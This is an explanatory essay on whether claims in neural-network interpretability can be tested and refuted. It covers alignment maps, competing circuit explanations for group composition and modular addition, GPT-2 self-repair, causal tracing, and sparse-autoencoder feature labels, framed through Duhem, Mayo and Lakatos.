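To see how such a map works, suppose the network in the box checks whether each digit is odd and compares the results, but a researcher wants to show that it adds the digits. Every pair of digits produces its own activations, so her map can label those for 3 and 4 "total 7" and those for 2 and 1 "total 3". She then replaces the total of 3 with 7 in the run on 2 and 1. This combines a total of 7 with other values that belong to 2 and 1, which never happens in an ordinary run. The map can therefore turn the combination into any activations she chooses, including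 some that make the rest of the network give the right answer for 7. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, so the intervention succeeds even though the map computes the sums and the network doesn't.

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. Their first network took four items and output whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. It had three layers of 16 units and was right more than 99 per cent of the time. They tested an algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the results. With linear maps, the interchange-intervention accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, but with non-linear maps it was close to perfect in every layer. The drop with linear maps therefore doesn't show that the two checks are easier to find early in the network. Even in a network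 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the most complex map reached more than 80 per cent accuracy.

One algorithm could not be fitted. It copies the first item and works out the answer from there, and its accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small to handle it, since the first item seems to be present in the activations. This leaves open how often a researcher with a limited map could fit a false algorithm in practice.

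They then tested Pythia language models on a version of the task with two names. The algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million never do. With a non-linear map, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. It also fitted the two small models after training, though less accurately. The theorem doesn't cover any of these cases, because it assumes a network that solves the task, so the evidence for them is experimental.

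The largest model started to do the task at about training step 3,000. The most complex map had near-perfect accuracy before training began and at every step after that. Simpler non-linear maps reached that accuracy later in training. Linear maps came close to it only once training was complete, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, which limits what these scores can show. The map had apparently learned what to do with particular names. Sutter and colleagues conclude that an alignment map should have to work on inputs it was not trained on. This requirement is good but not sufficient, because the suspicious direction in GPT-2 also worked on new names.

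### Is it fair to allow only linear maps?

The theorem no longer applies if only linear maps are allowed, and there is a reasonable argument for this restriction. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer, so it can immediately use a feature that lies along a direction. A complicated map may extract something that the network would need several more layers to compute. The Pythia results also suggest that how well linear maps fit depends on what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues find this intuition appealing but say they can't justify it formally. They add that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task.

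The other difficulty is that networks may not store everything linearly. Researchers have found that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can store sequences in a fundamentally non-linear way. Someone who tried only linear maps on such a network could reject the algorithm it really uses. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix, but these examples are weaker. A circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can pick out the whole plane. Sutter and colleagues themselves report a clarification by Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn that a linear feature may have several dimensions.

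This is Duhem's problem again, with the algorithm as the theory and the alignment map as an auxiliary hypothesis. The theorem shows that a defender who is free to change the map can always keep the algorithm. But the unrestricted map is hardly the non-trivial auxiliary Grünbaum asked for, because it was built from the answers the algorithm was supposed to give.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* responds to the results of Sutter and colleagues by treating any restriction on the map as an assumption that researchers should report. It also recommends comparing the score with a null model. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. For a neural network, the researcher can randomise the weights many times, fit a new map each time, and calculate

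(1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

A small value means that random networks rarely score as well as the real one. With 20 random networks, the value is 1/21, or about 0.05, if none of them matches the real network's score, and 21/21, or 1, if all of them do. A non-linear map that reaches 100 per cent on every untrained Pythia model would get a value of 1, so its perfect score on a trained model would be no evidence that training had produced the algorithm.

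This comparison makes the choice between linear and non-linear maps less a matter of taste, because a researcher can increase the map's complexity and stop trusting it once random networks do as well as the trained one. But a trained network can beat every random network and still fit two incompatible algorithms, as Méloux and colleagues found with XOR. Someone who claims that the box's network adds the digits should therefore also fit maps of the same complexity for the algorithm that compares odd and even digits, and look for interventions on which the two algorithms give different results.

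## Which published circuit explanations were challenged or replaced, and on what evidence?

In 2023 two research teams trained the same kind of small network on the same task and published incompatible explanations of how the network did it. The network was given two of the 120 possible shuffles of five cards and had to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. The task is called group composition because mathematicians call a set of reversible operations like this a group.

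### Two explanations of combined shuffles

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network combines shuffles by multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each shuffle can have a matrix such that multiplying two shuffles' matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. In their account, the network turns its two inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each of the 120 possible answers by comparing its matrix with the product. The right answer gets the highest score.

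They had good evidence for this. Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When they removed the main matrix product from the hidden units' activations, the loss (a measure of error) rose from almost zero to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing. Removing the parts of the activations that did not belong to a product made no difference.

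Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same design and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for a one-number matrix that records whether a shuffle is odd or even. Instead, each hidden unit received only a few distinct values. Each value was shared by a set of shuffles called a coset, such as all 24 shuffles that move the card in position 5 to position 1.

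A unit of this kind works by making two numbers cancel. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in position 5 to position k, and the second moves the card in position j to position 1. The card that started in position 5 ends in position 1 exactly when j = k. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the second shuffle contributes 6 − 2j to the unit and the first contributes 2k − 6, so the total is

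(6 − 2j) + (2k − 6) = 2(k − j)

which is zero when j = k. The unit passes on only positive totals, so it is active when k is greater than j, and another unit with the signs reversed is active when k is smaller. If either is active, the card did not go from position 5 to position 1. With units for all 25 pairs of starting and finishing positions, the network can rule out every answer but one.

Output scores were little help in choosing between these mechanisms. With the main family of matrices, a candidate answer scores higher the more cards it puts in the same position as the right answer, while in the coset account it scores higher the more cosets it shares with the right answer. For cosets like the one above, the number of shared cosets equals the number of cards in the same position.

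The coset account implies that hidden units take only a few distinct values, which matrix multiplication gives no reason to expect. But Stander and colleagues noticed these values before they worked out the coset mechanism, so the values were not a prediction. They therefore tested the mechanism by changing the networks in several ways, and the results were what cosets would imply. In one test, the loss fell when units output the absolute value of a negative total instead of zero, which seemed to favour cosets over matrices.

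### A test that a wrong explanation also passes

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 53. Because 53 is prime, the only cosets are single numbers and the full set of 53, so the coset mechanism is impossible. The table gives the average accuracy of 128 networks of each kind.

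| Change to the network | Combining shuffles | Adding, with remainder after 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the tables that encode the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Pass on the size of negative totals | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change reduced the loss in both kinds of network. The coset account predicted the results correctly, but the same results appear in networks where it must be false, so the interventions were not a severe test in Mayo's sense.

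Wu and colleagues then proposed a mechanism that combines parts of both earlier accounts, in which the values in a single unit come from one family of matrices and are also constant on cosets. In the example above, the unit in effect compares the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, which are assigned to the five positions. Neither earlier group had worked out how the units fit together. Wu and colleagues found that in many networks all the units for one family of matrices use the same set of numbers.

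This makes it possible to show why the network is right. Write v(k) for the number attached to position k. For any candidate answer, let w be the shuffle that remains after undoing both inputs, so that w leaves every card in place exactly when the candidate is right. For the main family of matrices, their formula reduces to

score = constant − the sum over k of max(0, v(w(k)) − v(k))

where w(k) is the position to which w moves the card in position k. If the candidate is right, nothing moves and the sum is zero. If it is wrong and the five numbers are all different, at least one card has to move to a position with a higher number, and the score drops. The score depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, so a network that follows the formula exactly and gets one pair of shuffles right will get all 14,400 pairs right.

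### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation with a compact proof, a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy that takes less work than trying every input. A program first uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly. It then calculates M, the smallest lead that the right answer has over any other in the idealised network. Because of the symmetry, one run is enough. Finally, it calculates an upper limit L on how much of that lead the real network could lose by differing from the ideal. Wherever

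M > L

the real network must also give the right answer. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of input pairs for which this holds. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program measures how far the real weights are from the ideal. It produces a low one, often zero.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to combine shuffles. Measuring accuracy by trying every input took 2.20 seconds per network, while the proof based on their explanation took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but for about half it guaranteed nothing. Many of these proofs failed because the network's units did not share one set of numbers or because some of the necessary pairs were missing. Among the 55 networks without either fault, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7 per cent. This average slightly overstates how well the proof works,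 because Wu and colleagues found the faults by examining the networks whose proofs had failed. Still, anyone can check the weights for these faults without running the proof.

The proof based on cosets gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0 per cent for every network. This doesn't refute the coset explanation, because Wu and colleagues had to turn another group's informal description into a program, and they assumed the worst wherever the description left something open, such as how strongly the units affect each answer. They acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They conclude that a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation but a low one is only weak evidence against it, whereas interventions tend to give stronger evidence against an explanation than for it.

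No one had stated rival predictions about these guarantees in advance, and Wu and colleagues wrote both programs. Their explanation does have some support from an earlier result by Chughtai and colleagues, who were surprised that networks learned one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues' explanation, the common family needs at least 25 units and the rare one at least 100. This difference in frequency is a new fact for the theory in Zahar's sense, as long as Wu and colleagues did not use it to find the mechanism.

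Matrix multiplication and cosets remain partial descriptions of the units, and the newer mechanism covers roughly half of the networks tested. Jaburi, who had worked on the compact proofs, and Ayonrinde noted in 2025 that nobody yet knew how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers also disputed how networks perform modular addition, in which the network receives a and b and must give the remainder of a + b after division by n. On a clock, n is 12, so three hours after 10 is 1.

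In early 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network adds numbers modulo 113. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and uses trigonometry to add the two angles. Chughtai and colleagues considered this a special case of their own algorithm, since a matrix can also represent a rotation. Later that year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues named Nanda's method the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* and described networks that add differently.

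Their pizza algorithm also starts with numbers on a circle, but it finds the point halfway between a and b. This point lies inside the circle, and its direction from the centre indicates the answer, as if the network were checking which slice of a pizza it is in. Let w be the angle between neighbouring numbers, or a whole multiple of it. The score for a candidate answer c is then

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

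pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both are highest when c is right, but the extra factor makes the pizza algorithm less reliable when a and b are far apart. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so it can't show whether the sum is 8 or 10. Networks can make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

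Zhong and colleagues compared two networks with n = 59. One had ordinary attention, which can combine the inputs differently each time, and the other had constant attention, which always combines them the same way.

| Measurement | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the score's response to small changes in a and in b | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
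| Accuracy using only three circles | 100% | 91.4% |

The pizza algorithm averages the two inputs, so the score should respond to both in the same way. The clock algorithm multiplies them, so the responses generally differ. Distance irrelevance is low when the score of the right answer depends mainly on a − b, as the extra factor in the pizza algorithm implies. Both measurements suggest that the first network uses the clock algorithm and the second uses the pizza algorithm.

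The clock and pizza algorithms made different predictions, because the extra factor follows from the algebra. But Zhong and colleagues give the responses and the dependence on a − b as their reasons for looking beyond the clock, so the pizza algorithm had to fit both from the start. Better evidence came from restricting the constant-attention network to one circle at a time. Its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza algorithm implies. The pizza formula then explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. The clock formula explained about 75 per cent, which might have seemed a reasonable fit without the pizza formula for comparison.

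This evidence refuted the assumption that a similar network trained on the same task would use the same algorithm, but not Nanda's explanation of his own network.

The pizza explanation also had a gap. One step has to turn the halfway point into the full angle of a + b, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed this step only by listing the outputs for every input, without showing how the units carry it out. Wu and colleagues describe an answer from other research on these networks, which fills in this part of the mechanism without replacing the rest. Each unit adds a wave for a to a wave for b, with its own offset, and passes on only positive totals. If the offsets are spread evenly around the circle, the weighted sum over many units approximates an integral, which is proportional to the pizza score.

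### One algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. The argument starts from the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. So a network could find an answer from 0 to 90 by working out its remainders for 7 and 13 and choosing the only number that fits both.

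Dividing the numbers into exact cosets requires an n that can be split into smaller factors, and 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate cosets instead. Each unit is active for numbers that are close together when you go round the circle in steps of a certain size. Units with other step sizes pick out other groups, and the right answer is the number that best fits all of them. After renumbering the circle to account for the step size, units from clock and pizza networks look alike.

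The theory also implies how many frequencies, or kinds of step, a network needs. Suppose it uses m frequencies chosen at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer will lead every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for n = 59 and nine are enough for n = 5,900. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with a wide range of n and found that the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n.

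This consequence can be tested, so the shared algorithm is more than a claim that some mechanism does the addition. But it rules out less than the clock or the pizza does. The calculation behind the formula gives each answer a score made of the same terms as the clock's, without the factor for a − b that separated the two networks in 2023. McCracken and colleagues compare the shared algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can write in several ways, which is a fair description at their level of detail. But predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires knowing whether it is a clock or a pizza. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that did not arrange the numbers in circles, and a universal algorithm has to account for those too.

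### The backup heads in GPT-2

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described the original circuit for this task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads in the circuit track the repeated name, and three "name mover" heads copy the other name to the output.

If those three heads supply the answer, removing them should greatly reduce GPT-2's preference for the right name. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' activations with averages from similar sentences, and the preference fell by only about 5 per cent. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the name. They added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit, which ended up with 26 of GPT-2's 144 heads.

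The compensation was a discovery, although it resembles a rescue because the defenders added parts to explain a failed prediction. Unlike Le Verrier with Vulcan, they could observe the parts they added. They could measure what each backup head wrote to the output before and after the removal, and another researcher could remove the backups as well. But nobody had proposed a rival circuit with backups before the experiment, and the result did not show why GPT-2 had them.

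One possible reason was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, which might lead the network to develop backups. OpenAI had used it for GPT-2. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed a layer of attention from a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, and the model still compensated. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for compensation, though it may still contribute.

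Later work also found compensation that needs no backup heads. Callum McDougall and colleagues studied a GPT-2 head that lowers the score of words that earlier parts of the model already favour. When the name movers are removed, this head has less to suppress, so the right name recovers some of its lead. They estimated in 2023 that this accounts for 39 per cent of the self-repair in the name task. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot between passages. Some of it came from the last step of the calculation, which divides the running total by its size. If removing a head shrinks that size from 10 to 8, each remaining part of the total counts for 25 per cent more.

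The explanation still includes the name movers and the finding that GPT-2 compensates for losing them. "Backup" now seems to describe what some heads do after damage without fully explaining the repair. Chen and colleagues' rival circuits also weaken the case for the circuit as a whole.

### Where does a model keep a fact?

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave a model a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the activations for "Space Needle", so that the model no longer completed the sentence with "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring the middle-layer MLP blocks at the last part of the subject's name did the most to bring back the answer. They concluded that these blocks store facts, and showed that changing the weights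 of one block could make the model give a different city.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there for many individual facts, and found almost no relationship. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where tracing has the largest effect, but they often worked as well or better at other layers. Knowing which layer was edited helped a great deal in predicting success, and adding the tracing result barely improved the prediction. Hase and colleagues also redefined the edit in several ways to bring it closer to what tracing measures. Only one version showed a clear relationship, and even there tracing added little to the prediction.

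This was the cleanest of the four tests because the two views implied different results. Anyone using tracing to choose a layer was already relying on a definite prediction, while the rival view was that tracing and editing measure different things.

Restoring activations in the middle layers does bring back the answer, and editing the weights there does change it, as first reported. The evidence refuted the claim that tracing shows where to edit. It also removed much of the support for the claim that those weights store the fact, without refuting it. Tracing shows that information about the Space Needle passes through a place, but the weights there need not contain the fact. A successful edit doesn't show where the fact is stored either. Every layer adds to the same running total, so a new value written at one layer may outweigh an old one stored at another.

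An edit might also work by activating a dormant pathway, as some of Makelov and colleagues' patches seemed to do. There would be better evidence that a block stores a fact if removing it erased that fact but not similar ones, and removing any other block didn't have the same effect. Self-repair makes even that hard to establish, because the model might still produce the fact after losing the block that normally supplies it.

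## Can a claim about what a feature represents be refuted?

Researchers use causal tracing and editing to study where a language model stores a fact. They also make claims about what an activation means, for example that one direction in the activations represents days of the week. Anyone can test this claim by giving the model a sentence containing "Thursday" and checking the activation along that direction. The claim can still be hard to refute, because whoever made it can often replace "days of the week" with another description that fits the same examples.

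### How researchers find and label features

Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If **x** stands for the activations at one place in the model, the autoencoder's copy, leaving out a constant, is

**x̂** = z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + ... + zₘ**d**ₘ

Each **d** is a direction in the dictionary, and each z, which can't be negative, is how active that direction is on the current input. In the standard version, training adjusts the directions and the rule for calculating the z's to minimise

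|**x** − **x̂**|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + ... + zₘ)

The first term penalises a bad copy, and the second penalises activity, which pushes most of the z's to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4), and the dictionary contains (1, 0) for "tree" and (0, 1) for "sidewalk". The autoencoder can copy the activations exactly with z's of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. If the dictionary also has (0.6, 0.8), for "tree beside a sidewalk", the autoencoder can make the same copy using only that direction, with a z of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. Training may therefore favour the combined direction if trees and sidewalks usually appear together. The learned features depend on the text and the penalty as well as the model.

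Researchers call each direction a feature before they know what, if anything, it represents. A large autoencoder has more than 100,000 features, so another language model usually writes the labels. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. Researchers give a language model up to 15 passages on which a feature is most active and ask it to write a label describing what they have in common. A second model gets the label and 100 passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The label's score is the share of passages the second model gets right, so guessing scores about 0.5. Good scores explain much of the optimism in titles such as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

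### One neuron with three meanings

Both labelling from top examples and the main worry about it predate sparse autoencoders. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied single units, or neurons, in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of particular songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top examples began with a date and described a historical event. Among sentences from novels, they described somebody taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set suggests a clear label that the other two contradict.

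Bolukbasi and colleagues then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how the sentences had been chosen. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, 82 per cent of those that most activated a random direction, and 14 per cent of those drawn at random. Nobody had any reason to think BERT used the random directions, so a pattern in the top examples is very weak evidence that a direction is special.

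This seems to happen because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences farthest along almost any direction are then likely to be neighbours, and so to resemble each other. Along some directions, however, certain words became steadily more or less common in all four datasets tested. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a label on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a consistent pattern means more when the examples come from varied text, but accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

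### Broader and narrower labels

Suppose someone had labelled neuron 221 "questions about songs" and then saw the Wikipedia sentences. They could narrow the label to "questions about songs on Quora", which no longer applies to Wikipedia, or broaden it to "mentions of particular works, events and objects", which covers all three datasets. Both new labels fit every sentence seen so far, and the broader one is so general that few sentences could count against it.

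Two labels for a feature can fit the same examples before any prediction has failed. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that must choose a gender when it translates "the doctor" into Spanish. In its training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could represent "doctor", in which case the model is biased, or "male", in which case the neuron only encodes the person's gender. Separating these labels would take a different kind of example, such as a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse, rather than more of the same data.

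Some labels are so vague that a defender can keep them unchanged when the neuron's behaviour seems to contradict them. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. One was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". A defender can cite "sentence-ending punctuation" if the neuron fires on question marks and "specifically periods" if it doesn't. More than 30 per cent of the labels contained "related to", which is vague enough to allow a similar defence.

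A label can also become a list of everything that has activated a feature so far. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) includes a machine-written label that covers both the word "security" and the letters "oz". Such a list will always fit the old examples, but it doesn't help predict what the feature will do on new ones.

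### Looking for errors in both directions

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the labels that GPT-4 itself had scored at 0.8 or more. They wrote sentences to which each label applied, and the neuron fired 64 per cent of the time. They also searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired, and the label applied only 50 per cent of the time. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

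These labels had scored well because the original test was easy to pass. It used ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can show up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of that is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

So the test would miss the mistake 99.5 per cent of the time, which hardly makes it severe in Mayo's sense. A better test includes near misses, inputs that closely resemble the label's examples but don't fit the label. For the label "years", a price of $2,003 is more informative than a sentence about pizza.

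It is harder to know what to conclude when a label applies but the feature is inactive. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention a feature for words that start with L. It may be inactive on "lion" if the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. The sparsity penalty encourages this, because it can be lower with one active feature than with two. Someone defending the label "starts with L" can therefore attribute the inactivity to the lion feature. A researcher can check this auxiliary hypothesis, because the lion feature has to be active whenever the general feature is inactive on "lion", and the general feature should still fire on L words that have no feature of their own. If the defender says only that some other feature must have taken over, the researcher has nothing to check.

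### Does behaviour follow the feature?

A feature can fire on years without the model using it to calculate anything. Huang and colleagues therefore also used interchange interventions. For example, if a group of neurons holds the year in "The year after 2023 is", then replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They tested this on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so some neurons did carry the information, but the labels picked out the wrong ones.

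This is poor evidence against any one label, though. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so a correctly labelled neuron might still have too little influence to pass the test.

The usual intervention with sparse autoencoders is steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. In a 2024 demonstration called Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing up the bridge. If steering has no effect at any reasonable strength, that is evidence against the claim that the model uses the feature. Successful steering is weaker evidence for the feature's label than it seems.

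*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labelled as mentions of tennis. Amplifying it produced text about other sports. If any text about sport had counted as a success, the test would have confirmed "tennis", although "sport" fits the result better. The result can also depend on the steering strength. Some coffee features in the same paper had no visible influence until the multiplier reached 10 or more. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a feature was labelled as statements in which an AI system disclaims abilities or feelings, but stronger steering produced a different kind of text, which a test at only one strength would have missed. Strong steering may also work through a dormant pathway, as the patch did in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network.

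Steering doesn't need a label. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes methods that instead choose features by their statistical correlation with the desired behaviour. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), choosing only the features with the highest correlations doesn't give the best steering. Top examples are evidence about what activates a feature, which is a separate fact from what happens when somebody amplifies it.

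The evidence is better when researchers measure both what a feature responds to and how it affects the model's output, and the results agree. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on a driving model. Researchers edited images to give the car a reason to stop and recorded how each feature responded. They also amplified each feature and measured the change in braking. The features that responded to the edits also tended to change the braking as expected, which supports the claim that they have something to do with stopping. But a feature for one kind of obstacle and a feature for any reason to brake could both pass these tests. Choosing between those labels would require edits that give the car a reason to brake other than that kind of obstacle.

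### Readable features in random networks

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. A judge model then used each label to predict whether marked words in a passage activated the feature. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models.

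They also ran a control in which each word entered the network as fresh random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores were close to chance. This suggests that the ordinary random networks did so well because a word still enters them as the same numbers each time, so a feature can detect it even though the network has learned nothing. In one network with entirely random weights, a feature fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Its machine-written label was that it represented people or entities with authority over something. "The letters Stark" is a much better label and may well be true, but that would not show that the network had learned anything.

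Trained networks did have different features from random ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. A feature that fires on one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight words has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features that fired on many words still had accurate labels. In random networks, entropy stayed low, and features that fired on many words tended to have poor labels. The average label score did not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A researcher can turn such comparisons into a statistical test, but only after choosing a measure that training ought to change.

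Korznikov and colleagues left the language model, Google's Gemma 2, unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. For one of their measures, editing, they replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", aiming to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. The columns below give scores for two autoencoder designs, and a perfect score is 1.

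| What stayed random | Variation reproduced | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| The directions, with some freedom to move | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| The directions, completely fixed | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| The rule for when features fire, except its threshold | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match fully trained autoencoders. This conclusion is fair only for the second row, where the directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A direction at the 0.8 limit has a learned part 0.6 times as long as the whole, which leaves a lot of room for learning. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse. Still, random directions achieved an editing score of about 0.6, which should worry anyone who takes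 a successful edit as proof that a feature is real. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current tests and "not a verdict against SAEs".

### A different seed, different features

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired each feature with its best counterpart in the other autoencoder. They counted the two as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the weights that determine what activates them and between the weights that determine what they add to the copy. Two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each, trained on a small Pythia model, shared 42 per cent of their features. Two with about 131,000 features each, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent.

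Features that appeared in only one autoencoder had worse labels on average, but some had good ones. One such feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The feature's nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words.

This counts against the claim that the feature is one of the model's own basic parts, because another autoencoder of the same kind reproduced the activations without it. It doesn't refute the label about court citations, which may still describe the feature very well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

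Each run may find a different sample from a long list of real features, in which case training more autoencoders should eventually produce a match for every feature. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in one autoencoder still had no match in the other eight. That share was falling slowly as the number of seeds grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that falls to zero, although nine runs aren't many to extrapolate from. Training length and autoencoder design also matter. Longer training increased the overlap, and earlier researchers had found more than 90 per cent of features shared on GPT-2, using smaller autoencoders of an older design.

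### Are there atomic features?

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea that a model has one true set of features. They assume that the model's activations are exact sums of "atomic" features, with M features in total and at most K active at a time. They prove that if the inputs include a rich enough range of combinations, any other dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly must sometimes use at least K active features, or at least 2K if it has fewer than M features in total. For example, a dictionary with "tree beside a sidewalk" but no "tree" can describe a lone tree only by adding something like "no sidewalk". If the assumption about the activations is true, the atomic features can be identified among dictionaries this small and sparse.

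The theory also implies that a small autoencoder should find the most common atoms, and a larger one should keep those and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. About 70 per cent of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoders had a match in all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. Principal component analysis, an older method, usually found no shared features across collections, and never more than 15 per cent.

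Their riskiest prediction, which follows from the atomic theory, was that general features that disappear as autoencoders grow should come back once the autoencoder is large enough. A "starts with L" feature, for example, might disappear when more specific features replace it. Researchers had generally expected features to keep splitting into narrower ones, but Peng and colleagues found cases where general features came back, in hierarchies such as geography and biological species. Lakatos asked for new predictions of this sort.

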